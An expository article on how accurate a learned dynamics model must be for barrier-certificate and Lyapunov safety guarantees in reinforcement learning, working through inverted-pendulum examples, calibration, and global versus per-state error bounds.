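# How accurate a learned dynamics model must be for safety guarantees

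## Dynamics models, safe states and safety certificates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Errors are harmless in a game or a simulator, but on a real robot or car they can break the machine or injure someone. Part of the field therefore works on agents that learn without ever entering certain states. One approach gives the agent a *dynamics model*, a learned function that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the agent's action. The agent can then check a behaviour before trying it, and can sometimes prove that the behaviour will never end in an accident. But the proof is based on the model's predictions, which may differ from what the real system does. How accurate must the model be, and in which states, for the proof to hold for the real system?

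A common small test is a pole on a pivot, with a motor that can push it to either side. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a strict form of this test, in which the pole must never fall, either during training or afterwards. The agent starts with a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) that keeps the pole up but earns almost no reward, and it has to find a better one. The pole counts as fallen once it leans more than 1.5 radians from the vertical, slightly short of horizontal. In one version of the task, the reward is highest when the pole leans as far as the motor can hold it, about 0.41 radians, so the best behaviour is very close to states where the motor can't stop the pole from falling.

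Agents that learn what is dangerous by comparing safe runs with failed ones cannot meet this standard, because they need failures to learn from. Luo and Ma report at least 80 failed runs for such methods on a simple pendulum. A dynamics model lets an agent predict a failure that has never happened, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that methods using such a model generally need a coarse model, an initial set of safe states and a backup controller to start with. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues suggest designing the first policy from a rough physical model, reasoning that most such models are accurate near the target state and less accurate further away (*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, 2017).

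For the pendulum, the state s consists of the angle θ and the angular velocity ω, and the action a is the motor's torque. The true next state is f(s, a), and the model's prediction of it is f̂(s, a). The *model error* is the distance between the two for one step. Once the agent commits to a policy π, the current state s alone determines the next state, f(s, π(s)). In each *round* of learning, the agent collects data, refits the model and recomputes the set of states in which it can prove its policy safe.

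### Viable and irrecoverable states

The designer can specify which states are unsafe, which for the pendulum are all those with |θ| above 1.5. Recognising these states is not enough to avoid them, because the pole may become impossible to save well before |θ| reaches 1.5.

The physics shows how. In the version that the software library prt-rl documents, the pole's angular acceleration is 15 sin θ + 3τ, where τ is the torque. Gymnasium, a library of standard test tasks, publishes a reward formula for the pendulum that implies a torque limit of 2, so the motor contributes at most 6 radians per second squared. Gravity exceeds that once sin θ passes 0.4, at 0.41 radians, which matches Luo and Ma's figure. Now let the pole stand exactly upright but already moving at speed ω, with the motor braking at full strength. By the time the lean has reached θ, the square of the speed is

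ω² + 30(1 − cos θ) − 12θ.

The pole stops only if this expression reaches zero by 0.41 radians, since past that angle the motor can no longer slow it. Solving for ω gives a limit of about 1.56 radians per second for an upright pole. (This assumes continuous time; a simulator with steps of 0.05 seconds will give a slightly different figure.) An upright pole moving at 2 radians per second violates no safety constraint, but it will fall whatever the agent does. At a lean of 0.3 radians, where Luo and Ma start their upright task, the limit for outward motion drops to about 0.42 radians per second. Their pole starts at 0.9 radians per second towards the vertical, and it would be certain to fall if it started at that speed in the other direction.

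Luo and Ma call a state *viable* if at least one policy starting from it never reaches an unsafe state. A state that is neither unsafe nor viable is *irrecoverable*. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car moving so fast and so close to a pedestrian that even immediate braking cannot prevent a collision. They assume that a safety violation follows within some fixed number of steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state, so a planner with a perfect model needs to look only that many steps ahead. No policy can guarantee safety forever in a system with unbounded random noise, so Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, call a state viable if some policy starting from it stays safe with high probability over a finite horizon.

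The word "safe" is confusing in this literature because authors use it differently. Eisele and colleagues apply it to every state outside the failure set, including the state of a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground. They note that other authors reserve the word for viable states, as Thomas and colleagues do.

A designer can list the unsafe states without knowing any physics, but determining the irrecoverable states also requires the dynamics, as *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) observes. An error in the model can therefore put the boundary of the irrecoverable states in the wrong place. If a model of the pendulum overstated the motor's strength by a tenth, the calculation above would put the limit for an upright pole at about 1.72 radians per second instead of 1.56, and an agent relying on it would wrongly treat an upright pole moving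 at 1.6 as recoverable. Understating the motor's strength would only make the agent more cautious than necessary.

### Forward invariance and barrier certificates

To establish safety by simulation, the agent would have to follow every trajectory forever. Control theory avoids this by using sets that no trajectory leaves. A set C is *forward invariant* under a policy π if f(s, π(s)) lies in C for every s in C. By induction, every trajectory that starts in C then stays in C. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, this replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on single states, which is easier to verify.

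A forward invariant set is not necessarily safe. A fallen pendulum that hangs motionless with the motor off stays where it is, so the set containing just that state is forward invariant even though the state is unsafe. The set of all permitted states, |θ| ≤ 1.5, contains no unsafe state, but it is not forward invariant, because it includes irrecoverable states from which trajectories leave it. The agent needs a set that is both forward invariant and free of unsafe states. A *certified set* is one that an analysis has shown to have both properties. All its states are viable, because the policy under analysis keeps the system safe from each of them. A certified set is therefore a subset of the set of all viable states, which *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls the viability kernel, and it may leave out many of those states.

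A *barrier certificate* is a function h that marks out such a set by its sign. In the form that Luo and Ma use, it has to meet three requirements:

1. h(s₀) ≥ 0 for every possible starting state s₀.
2. h(s) < 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. If h(s) ≥ 0, then h(f(s, π(s))) ≥ 0.

The certified set is C = {s : h(s) ≥ 0}. Requirement 1 places the start inside C, requirement 2 keeps the unsafe states out, and requirement 3 makes C forward invariant.

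A valid certificate for the pendulum has to depend on velocity as well as angle. The obvious candidate, h(s) = 1.5 − |θ|, uses only the angle. It meets requirements 1 and 2, since a start at 0.3 radians gives h = 1.2 and every fallen pole gives a negative value. It fails requirement 3, because a pole at 1.49 radians moving outward at 1 radian per second has h = 0.01 and is past 1.5 radians within 0.05 seconds. A valid certificate also has to be negative at a lean of 0.3 radians with an outward speed of 0.9 radians per second, even though that state looks harmless.

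Only requirement 3 involves the dynamics. Luo and Ma build the other two into the formula for h, so the difficulty of finding a certificate comes from requirement 3. An agent that does not know f has to check this requirement on its model instead. Luo and Ma use a model that returns a *confidence set* F(s, a), the set of next states that are possible according to the model, and require h(s′) ≥ 0 for every s′ in F(s, π(s)). The conclusion then holds for the real system if the model is calibrated, meaning that the confidence set contains the true next state.

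*BarrierBench* (2025), which credits barrier certificates to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), uses the opposite sign convention, so the function is positive on unsafe states and at most zero on initial states. A related tool, the *control barrier function*, does not assume a particular policy. It requires each state in the set to have some action that keeps the function high enough at the next step, and the controller searches for that action. Luo and Ma use the plain barrier certificate because they treat the policy and the model as one closed system.

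### Lyapunov functions and convergence

Control theorists often want a system to settle at a target state, such as the pole upright and at rest, as well as avoid accidents. The standard proof that it will settle uses a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. Berkenkamp and colleagues compare this decrease to going downhill. In many mechanical systems, the energy is a good candidate for v. In reinforcement learning, the total future cost under a policy can also serve as v if every state except the target has a positive cost.

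The exact condition they use is local. It applies to a level set, the states with v(s) ≤ c for some c > 0. If v(f(s, π(s))) < v(s) at every state in the level set other than the target, and if f is Lipschitz continuous (its output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes), then every trajectory that starts in the level set stays in it and converges to the target. The *region of attraction* is the set of all states from which the system converges to the target under the policy π. A level set that meets the condition lies within this region and usually covers only part of it.

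*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (2026) describes the usual practice of certifying stability with Lyapunov functions and safety with barrier functions. Neither property implies the other. A policy that keeps rocking the pole gently from side to side is safe, and a barrier certificate can prove it, but no Lyapunov function exists for the upright position because the pole never settles there. One of Luo and Ma's tasks, with a pole on a moving cart, rewards large swings within the permitted angle, so a policy that provably converged to the vertical would perform poorly. Conversely, a pole that topples, swings through the bottom and comes back up to rest has converged to the target but passed through unsafe states. A level set of the Lyapunov function v therefore serves as a certified set only if it contains no unsafe state.

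Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid the second problem by defining failure as the state leaving the region of attraction. The motor of their simulated pendulum is too weak to recover the pole beyond a certain angle. Their learning algorithm starts from a small region around the upright position and tries to enlarge it without the state ever leaving it.

### The claim that local extrapolation suffices

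Both kinds of certificate use a check of single steps to prove a claim about the entire future. Such a proof seems to need a model that is right everywhere, because a single wrong prediction, perhaps in a state the agent has never visited, could break the induction. The formal assumptions in this literature are consistent with this. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a bound on the model's error that holds, with high probability, for all states and actions at once. Thomas and colleagues, and Luo and Ma, define a calibrated model by its behavior on every state-action pair.

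A careful agent cannot collect data everywhere, because it may gather it only where it can already prove itself safe. An agent balancing a pole, for example, never sees the pole fall. But to enlarge its certified set, a careful agent must predict what happens in states just outside its experience. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this means generalising to states that the agent has not visited and that may be unsafe.

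Luo and Ma accept that their method relies on the model, a group of neural networks, to extrapolate to unvisited states, but they claim that "local extrapolation suffices". *Local extrapolation* is prediction at unvisited states close to visited ones. They explain that each round's new data, together with the networks' ability to generalise, reduces the error at these nearby states, and the certified set can then grow in the next round. They contrast this with an earlier method by Richards and colleagues (2018), which learns a Lyapunov function for a fixed dynamics model, and say that they do not assume a "globally accurate" one.

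Luo and Ma make the claim that local extrapolation suffices while describing an algorithm, and they attach no theorem to it. They say in a footnote that they do not aim for end-to-end formal guarantees, because worst-case statements about neural networks and their uncertainty are hard to obtain. They also do not specify what local extrapolation suffices for. They could mean that accuracy near the visited states is enough to keep the pole from falling, or that it is enough to let the certified set grow from round to round, but their explanation covers only the growth of the set.

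## Global error, average error and error bounds for each state

Luo and Ma's claim concerns how accurate a model has to be, and accuracy can mean several things. The model error e(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − f̂(s, a)‖ usually varies from state to state, and authors summarise it in three ways:

- The *global model error* is the largest value of e(s, a) over all states and actions.
- The *average error* is the mean of e(s, a) over some distribution of states and actions, usually that of the collected data.
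- An *error bound for each state* is a function b such that e(s, a) ≤ b(s, a) for every s and a. Despite the name, it can also depend on the action.

A model's global error, average error and error bounds for each state can differ enormously. Near the upright position sin θ is almost equal to θ, so engineers often replace sin θ with θ. Berkenkamp and colleagues start from a pendulum model linearised in this way, with a mass that is too low and no friction. Suppose the linearisation is the model's only fault. It then predicts an angular acceleration of 15θ + 3τ instead of 15 sin θ + 3τ, and after a step of 0.05 seconds its predicted velocity is wrong by 0.75 |θ − sin θ| radians per second. The error is about 0.0001 at a lean of 0.1 radians, 0.009 at 0.41 radians and 0.38 at 1.5 radians. It is largest when the pole hangs straight down, at 2.36, which is the global error (counting velocity only).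 If the data come from a pole that stays within 0.1 radians of the vertical, spread evenly over that range, the average error is about 0.00003. The formula 0.75 |θ − sin θ| is the tightest possible error bound for each state, but an agent that doesn't know f can't compute it.

### What a low average leaves open

Training reduces a model's average loss. Each of Luo and Ma's networks outputs a normal distribution over next states and is trained to make the recorded next states as probable as possible, on average, over the transitions the agent has stored. A low training loss therefore means good predictions on typical stored transitions, but one bad prediction at an unusual state can still invalidate a safety proof.

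A model that is exact on 99.9% of state visits and wrong by one radian on the other 0.1% has an average error of only 0.001 radians. If the visits are independent, the probability of encountering at least one of these errors in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One episode of Luo and Ma's task of moving a cart with a pole balanced on it lasts 1,000 steps. An episode of their upright task lasts 200 steps, so the probability is about 18%.

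Real visits are not independent, because consecutive states lie close together. Whatever the dependence, a run of 1,000 steps will contain one bad step on average. But the probability that a run contains at least one can be as low as 0.1%, if one run in a thousand spends all its time among the bad states, or as high as 100%, if every run passes through them once. The average error is the same in both cases. By Markov's inequality, if the average error is 0.001 radians, at most 1% of visits can have an error of 0.1 radians or more, but the average does not show where those visits are.

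The figure of 0.1% also applies only to the policy that collected the data. A new policy may visit the bad states far more often, and optimisation makes this likely. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) explains that a planner searches for the actions with the most favourable predicted outcomes, and some predictions are favourable only because they are wrong. The survey describes a similar weakness in safety rules that limit an expected cost, since a planner can satisfy such a rule while allowing a few severe violations.

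### The cost of a single global bound

A bound on the global error avoids all these problems. If the error is at most ε everywhere, the ball of radius ε around the prediction f̂(s, a) always contains the true next state. An agent can use these balls as its confidence sets, and a certificate that passes when checked over them holds for the real system. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) makes an assumption of this type, that the model error lies in one fixed set with a stated probability.

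A global error bound applies the model's largest error to every state. For the linearised pendulum, that error is 2.36 radians per second, and it occurs when the pole hangs upside down, where a safe agent never goes. An agent that has only this bound must allow for the error at every step, even when the pole is nearly upright, so its confidence sets span 4.7 radians per second in velocity. But the motor can save an upright pole only at speeds below 1.56 in either direction, a span of 3.1, and at a lean of 1.5 radians the recoverable velocities span only about 3.4. No confidence set fits inside the viable states, so the agent cannot certify any state.

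Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, describe the same effect for robots that follow a planned path. Their proof surrounds the path with a tube that the robot stays inside. With one error bound for the whole space, large errors far from the training data would make the tube enormous and could rule out every plan. They therefore use a bound e(x, u) that varies with the state x and the action u, and apply it only within a fixed distance of the training data. (Their model predicts the rate of change of the state, so the bound applies to that rate.)

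Even for a linear system, a single worst-case error bound is too conservative in some states. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) studies systems whose next state is one matrix times the state plus another matrix times the action. The effect of errors in the matrices grows with the size of the state and action, so the worst-case error over a large region is far greater than the error near the origin. The paper first builds a safety filter using the worst-case error, then relaxes it using the error bound at the current state.

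One compromise is a single error bound for a limited region. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) illustrates this with a one-dimensional system, where the learned and true dynamics differ by at most 0.1859 on the interval from −1 to 2. The bound is not guaranteed to hold outside this interval, so a planner that relies on it must keep the system inside. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) instead treats the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance and gives each state its own set of possible disturbances, all within one global set. The paper stresses that any guarantee requires these sets to capture the real disturbance correctly.

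### Calibrated models

That requirement is calibration in Luo and Ma's sense, which means that f(s, a) ∈ F(s, a) for every state s and action a. The definition places no limit on the size of F(s, a), so a model that always returns the whole state space is calibrated, although no one could certify anything useful with it.

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a weaker sense. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain, and a dynamics model is calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the true next state 90% of the time. Like a low average error, this kind of calibration describes all the predictions together, so a model can have it and still be overconfident in the predictions that matter. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that good calibration on average does not show that the plans selected for execution are calibrated, because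 the planner keeps selecting the most favorable predictions.

Berkenkamp and colleagues state their assumption with a probability. Their statistical model gives, after n measurements, a prediction μₙ(s, a) and an uncertainty σₙ(s, a). They assume that scaling factors βₙ exist such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)‖₁ ≤ βₙ σₙ(s, a) for all states s, all actions a and all n ≥ 0.

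The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute errors in the state's components, here angle and velocity. The right-hand side is an error bound for each state. To put it in Luo and Ma's form, let F(s, a) be the set of all next states within βₙσₙ(s, a) of the prediction. Since σₙ is usually small near the data and large far away, having little data on a hanging pole no longer loosens the bound for an upright one. σₙ usually comes from a Gaussian process or an ensemble.

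The true dynamics f are fixed in this statement, and the randomness comes from measurement noise, so δ is the probability of collecting misleading data.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues use a similar assumption for car racing and drone flight. They bound each component of the next state separately and divide δ equally among the components, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. They use Gaussian processes but note that any probabilistic model with such an error bound would be enough for safety.

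### Joint and per-state probability

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a *joint* probability, meaning that with probability 1 − δ, the bound holds at every state and action and after every update. A *per-state* probability is much weaker, because it means only that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ at any one state chosen in advance.

Suppose an agent checks its certificate at 10,000 grid points, and the error bound at each point holds with probability 95%. On average, 500 of the bounds are false. Errors at neighbouring points tend to occur together, so the false bounds may be concentrated in a few data sets, but the per-state probability does not guarantee this. Every data set could produce some false bounds, in which case every certificate would rely on at least one false bound.

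By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. All 10,000 bounds therefore hold together with probability at least 95% if each fails with probability at most 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. For normally distributed errors, this raises the scaling factor β from about 2 to about 4.6. The confidence intervals become more than twice as wide, which shrinks the certified set.

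In their experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical intervals conservative and fixed βₙ at 2 to learn from less data. They acknowledge that this gives a per-state probability instead of a joint one. Their theorem needs a joint probability, so it does not cover the experiment, although the region they computed for the simulated pendulum did lie inside the true region of attraction. Using a constant scaling factor is a common shortcut, and the survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) lists it among the heuristics in use. For robust safety guarantees, the survey recommends non-Bayesian bounds, which treat the unknown function as fixed rather than random.

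Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured how often the shortcut fails. They generated 100 random functions and, for each function, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set and checked whether the whole function lay within β = 2 posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean. The bound failed somewhere for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function.

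A second test used SafeOpt, an algorithm that is meant to find the maximum of an unknown function without trying any input whose value lies below a safety threshold. With β = 2 on one test function, it tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. Both tests used one-dimensional functions, not dynamics models, so the rates don't carry over to a pendulum. In the first test, the measurements came from between 0 and 1 while the check covered −2 to 2, so three quarters of the checked range lay outside the data. A learning agent faces a milder version of this problem whenever it certifies states it has not visited.

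Newer bounds are joint from the start. The bound in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all inputs in a bounded region and all amounts of data at once. A guarantee can also be joint over time without covering every state. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) concerns robots that must avoid a moving hazard. Its method scores each recorded episode by the largest error in the forecast of the hazard's position, relative to a chosen scale, and uses these scores to set the safety margins. One probability then covers the whole episode. This works because the hazard moves the same way whatever the robot does. The robot's own prediction error depends on its actions, and the method does not calibrate it.

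### True bounds and tight bounds

A model can be accurate or calibrated without being both. Suppose two agents have models of the pendulum that are exact except for the motor's strength, which is 6 radians per second squared. The first agent estimates 5.5, with a range from 4 to 7. The second estimates 6.2, with a range from 6.1 to 6.3. The second estimate is closer to the true value, but only the first range contains it.

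Each agent plans for the weakest motor in its range. By the calculation used earlier for an upright pole, the vague model certifies speeds up to about 1.04 radians per second. All of these are recoverable, but the agent gives up the speeds between 1.04 and 1.56, a third of the recoverable range. The precise model certifies speeds up to about 1.59, but a pole at 1.58 will fall. It wrongly certifies only a thin band of states, but that band lies at the edge of the viable states, and a reward like the one in Luo and Ma's tilting task draws the agent towards that edge. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes both outcomes for safety filters built on learned models, where prediction errors can make a filter too conservative or, more dangerously, overconfident in unsafe regions.

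Calibration determines whether a guarantee is true, and the tightness of the bounds determines how many states it covers. Accuracy still matters because it limits how tight a true bound can be. A symmetric range around 6.2 must reach down to 6.0 to include the real motor strength, and it certifies speeds up to the full 1.56. A symmetric range around 5.5 must reach up to 6.0, and therefore down to 5.0, so it certifies speeds only up to about 1.30.

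Some certificates leave out model error. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) certifies a system consisting of a trained network plus random noise. For one network trained on pendulum data, the paper proves that, with probability at least 0.995, the pole stays within 12 degrees of the vertical and below a speed limit for a set number of steps. Applying this result to the physical pendulum would require a separate argument that the network and the noise together describe the pendulum correctly.

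Among valid bounds, tighter ones let a controller do more. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) tested the same safe controller with three different bounds, each with a permitted failure probability of 0.001. The controller's success rate varied with the bound and was lowest with an older one by Abbasi-Yadkori. In numerical experiments in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a rigorous bound gave uncertainty sets only slightly larger than those from common heuristics. But that bound requires a known limit on how irregular the unknown function is, which Fiedler and colleagues consider very hard to derive from ordinary prior knowledge.

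Luo and Ma's confidence sets do not meet their definition of calibration. Each set F(s, a) contains only the networks' mean predictions, which Luo and Ma call "a coarse approximation", so it contains the true next state only if one of the networks predicts it exactly. Checking the barrier certificate at these points may still be informative, since h is likely to be non-negative at a true next state close to them, but this assumes that the networks predict accurately, which calibration does not establish here. Luo and Ma describe obtaining a model with theoretically sound calibration as an open question, especially when the states differ from those in the training data, as they do in local extrapolation.

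## Why a safety proof consults the model only inside the certified set

Luo and Ma and Berkenkamp and colleagues both assume a model whose error bounds hold at every state and action, but the safety proof needs much less. It is an induction over time steps, with four premises about a policy π, a certified set C and the model's confidence sets F(s, a):

1. The starting state is in C.
2. C contains no unsafe state.
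3. For every s in C, the true next state f(s, π(s)) is in F(s, π(s)).
4. For every s in C, the whole of F(s, π(s)) is in C.

Suppose the system is in C at some step. Its next state lies in the confidence set by premise 3, and the confidence set lies in C by premise 4, so the system is still in C one step later. Since it starts in C by premise 1, it stays there forever, and by premise 2 it never reaches an unsafe state.

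The argument uses the model's predictions only for states s in C and the action π(s). The conclusion would still hold if all the model's other predictions were random numbers. Luo and Ma's certificate condition already has this restriction, since it applies only to states with h(s) ≥ 0.

The linearised pendulum model's global error of 2.36 radians per second ruled out any certificate. But the proof needs an error bound only for states in the certified set. If that set stays within 0.41 radians of the vertical, the error in it never exceeds 0.009 radians per second.

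Premise 3 may hold only with some probability, say 1 − δ for all states in C jointly. The guarantee then holds for the entire infinite run with probability at least 1 − δ. The risk does not build up from step to step because the true dynamics are fixed. If the bounds are correct throughout C, they remain correct at every step, and the system never leaves C.

The conclusion can also hold when premise 3 fails, because the true next state can be in C even if the confidence set missed it. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* makes a similar point about its safety function, which measures how far the system can stay from violating its constraints. If the model's bound is right at a state with probability q, then the probability that this function does not decrease there under the safe policy is at least q, because some values outside the bound are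 also harmless.

### Unvisited states inside the certified set

Premises 3 and 4 apply to every state in C, including those the agent has not visited. In a deterministic system with a single starting state, the states along a policy's trajectory form a forward invariant set. Once the agent has followed the trajectory back to an earlier state, it can certify the visited states and safely repeat the policy without a model. But it learns nothing and earns no more reward than before by repeating the policy, and any change to the policy takes the system off the trajectory.

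Luo and Ma aim to certify only states near the paths of current and past policies, so as not to waste the network's capacity on states with low reward. The certified sets in their experiments are still much larger than the trajectories inside them. For the task of moving a cart with a pole on it, they plot the certified set by cart position and pole angle, and it is a broad region around the thin path of the current policy. For the safety proof, "local" in their claim therefore has to mean anywhere in the certified set, however far the set extends from the data, and not just the visited states.

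A finite data set cannot establish premise 3 at an unvisited state without a further assumption about how the dynamics vary between states. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is impossible in general, so they assume Lipschitz continuity.

### Choosing the set after seeing the model

C is given in the four premises, but in practice the agent chooses it after fitting the model. Berkenkamp and colleagues choose the policy and the level c together, making c as large as possible while every grid point in the level set passes the check. Luo and Ma train the function h against the worst violations they can find, and add a penalty wherever the new h is lower than the previous round's. If this penalty is zero, the new certified set contains the old one.

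Both methods enlarge the certified set as far as the model's predictions allow. The set therefore stops growing too early where the model is too pessimistic, and takes in states it should exclude where the model is too optimistic. This makes it more likely to contain optimistic errors than a set fixed in advance. Luo and Ma's penalty may also make these errors last longer, because it penalizes removing a state that an earlier, worse model certified by mistake.

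Suppose an agent searches 20 candidate sets, none of which is forward invariant for the real system, and each has a 5% chance of passing the check because of model error. If the agent had fixed one candidate before collecting data, it would wrongly certify that set 5% of the time. If it searches all 20 and the errors are independent, the probability that it finds at least one that passes, and so relies on a false certificate, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

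Berkenkamp and colleagues assume joint bounds, which hold on whatever set the search picks, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every level set that the algorithm certifies lies in the true region of attraction of its policy. The proof uses the bounds only inside the final certified set C, but there is a good reason to assume calibration beyond it, because nobody knows beforehand where C will be.

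Even so, the bounds only have to hold wherever a candidate set could extend, for every action that a candidate policy could take there. Luo and Ma's formula for h is negative on all unsafe states, so none of their candidate sets can include a state where the pole leans more than 1.5 radians. Within that limit, the linearised model's error is at most 0.38 radians per second. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* similarly describes the usual assumption in its field as bounds that are correct either everywhere or at least in all permitted states.

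The bounds must also be wider when more of them have to hold at once. With 10,000 grid points, Boole's inequality gave a scaling factor β of about 4.6. If the agent fixed in advance a set of 1,000 of these points, it would give about 4.1. An agent that may choose any set from the whole grid has to use the larger factor, even if it ends up with only 1,000 points.

The standard remedy for this kind of selection is to test the chosen set on fresh data. That is difficult here because the doubtful states are the newly added ones, and the agent can't safely collect data there until the set has been verified.

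Eisele and colleagues restrict their agent to the states and actions where an ensemble of networks is confident, meaning that uncertainty from the networks' disagreement is below a threshold. They train a safety filter, which corrects dangerous actions, to avoid both failures and uncertain predictions. But networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction, and the threshold does not exclude those cases. Eisele and colleagues therefore say that safety in the model carries over to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate throughout the confident region.

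### The edge of the set in discrete time

Even inside C, the model's predictions matter most near the edge. A system that moves a limited distance per step can leave C on the next step only from a state within that distance of the edge. Deeper inside, a coarse limit on how fast the state can change is enough to prove the induction step, that the next state is also in C.

Suppose C contains every recoverable state of the pendulum, so an upright pole is in C at speeds up to about 1.56 radians per second. The worst the motor can do in one 0.05-second step is push the pole outward at full strength. An upright pole moving at less than about 1 radian per second is still recoverable after that push. The agent can conclude this from rough upper limits on gravity and motor strength, so it needs accurate predictions only at speeds between about 1 and 1.56. With 0.01-second steps, it needs them only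 between about 1.44 and 1.56.

So the saving depends on the step length. If the controller acts rarely, or the certified set is only a few steps wide, the set may have no states safely in its interior. This matters most at the start of learning, when the certified set is small.

In discrete time, checking only the edge of the set is not enough, because the state can jump over the edge without landing on it. Suppose C is the interval from −1 to 1 and the next state is 3x(1 − x²). Both endpoints move to 0, which is inside the interval, but 0.5 moves to 1.125, which is outside. For this reason, Wang and colleagues require that in discrete time every state in the set has its next state in the set.

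### The boundary in continuous time

In continuous time, the state can't jump, so it has to cross the boundary to leave the set. Nagumo's theorem, from 1942, says roughly that a closed set is forward invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, the system's velocity points into the set or along its boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) explains that the condition is trivially true in the interior, so only boundary points need checking. If the set is {s : h(s) ≥ 0} for a smooth function h whose gradient is not zero on the boundary, the condition is that h is not decreasing wherever h(s) = 0.

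*Invariance Conditions for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) notes that the theorem does not extend to discrete systems. *Finite Alphabet Control of Logistic Networks with Discrete Uncertainty* (2011) states that conditions of this type are sufficient for some linear discrete-time systems, but not for discrete-time systems in general.

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* applies the same idea to a model with errors. The method computes a safety function V by assuming the worst disturbance (the unknown part of the dynamics) that the model allows at each state. V is at least zero wherever the controller can keep the system within its constraints despite that disturbance. The paper proves that if, for some α ≥ 0, the model's set of possible disturbances contains the true one at every state x where V(x) = α, the safe policy never lets the system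 leave the region where V(x) ≥ α.

Because trajectories are continuous, one that leaves the region must pass through a state with V(x) = α. The model is right at those states, so the safe policy prevents V from falling any further. The model may be wrong on both sides of this boundary. Such errors affect the shape of V, because the method computes V from the whole model, but they don't invalidate the guarantee. The model needs to be right on the boundary for only one value of α, which can be anywhere between zero and V at the current state.

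This result greatly reduces how much of the model has to be right, but the agent still doesn't know which value of α, if any, is a good one. The paper therefore proposes estimating, as new measurements arrive, the probability that the model is right along at least one of these boundaries. If the probability drops below a threshold, the safe policy takes over early. The exact probability is impossible to compute, and the numerical methods the paper cites could approximate it for only about 25 sample points in total. A faster version uses only the probability that the model is right at the current state, but its guarantee covers only the next moment instead of all future time.

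The researchers tested the faster check on a quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. When they switched on a fan that the model did not account for, the quadrotor retreated from the disturbed region and stayed safe. The paper reports that without the check, such a disturbance can cause a crash even under a safe policy designed for the worst case, because the policy takes its worst case from the model.

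Most real controllers combine continuous and discrete time. The robot moves continuously, but its computer picks a new action only every few hundredths of a second and holds it until the next. An action chosen just inside the boundary may be wrong by the time the robot reaches the boundary. The model therefore again has to be accurate across a band about as wide as the distance the robot can move between two decisions, not just on the boundary itself. Wang and colleagues also warn that a discrete-time guarantee does not by itself ensure safety between steps.

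### Errors that change the certificate's value

Near the boundary, only part of the model error matters. In continuous time, let r(s) be the true rate of change of the state under the policy and r̂(s) the model's prediction of it. The rate of change of the certificate h is then

∇h(s) · r(s) = ∇h(s) · r̂(s) + ∇h(s) · (r(s) − r̂(s)).

Model error enters only through the last term, which this section will call δ. Only a negative δ can break the guarantee. An error parallel to the boundary gives δ = 0, and an error that makes the true h rise faster than predicted gives a positive δ, which makes the system safer than the model predicts.

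Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, use this to make the learning problem smaller. Their robot is a Segway, a two-wheeled platform that balances like an inverted pendulum. Its state consists of position, velocity, pitch angle θ and pitch rate ω, and their certificate is

h = ½(θ_max² − (θ − θ_e)² − cω²),

where θ_e is the angle of balance, θ_max limits the lean and c sets the weight of the pitch rate. Position and velocity do not appear in h, so a model could mispredict where the Segway goes by several metres without affecting the certificate, provided it got the pitch right. Since ω is by definition the rate of change of θ, the only error left is in the angular acceleration. The formula multiplies this error by cω, so it has no effect at a moment when the Segway is not rotating.

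Taylor and colleagues record h during each run, compute its rate of change numerically, and train a model to predict the gap between this rate and the one expected from a rough physical model. The learned model predicts a single number, however many components the state has, so they don't need to learn all the dynamics. After each run they refit the learned model and update the controller. The new controller may take the system to states where the estimate is poor, so they blend it with the original controller and give the new one more weight as their trust in the learned model grows.

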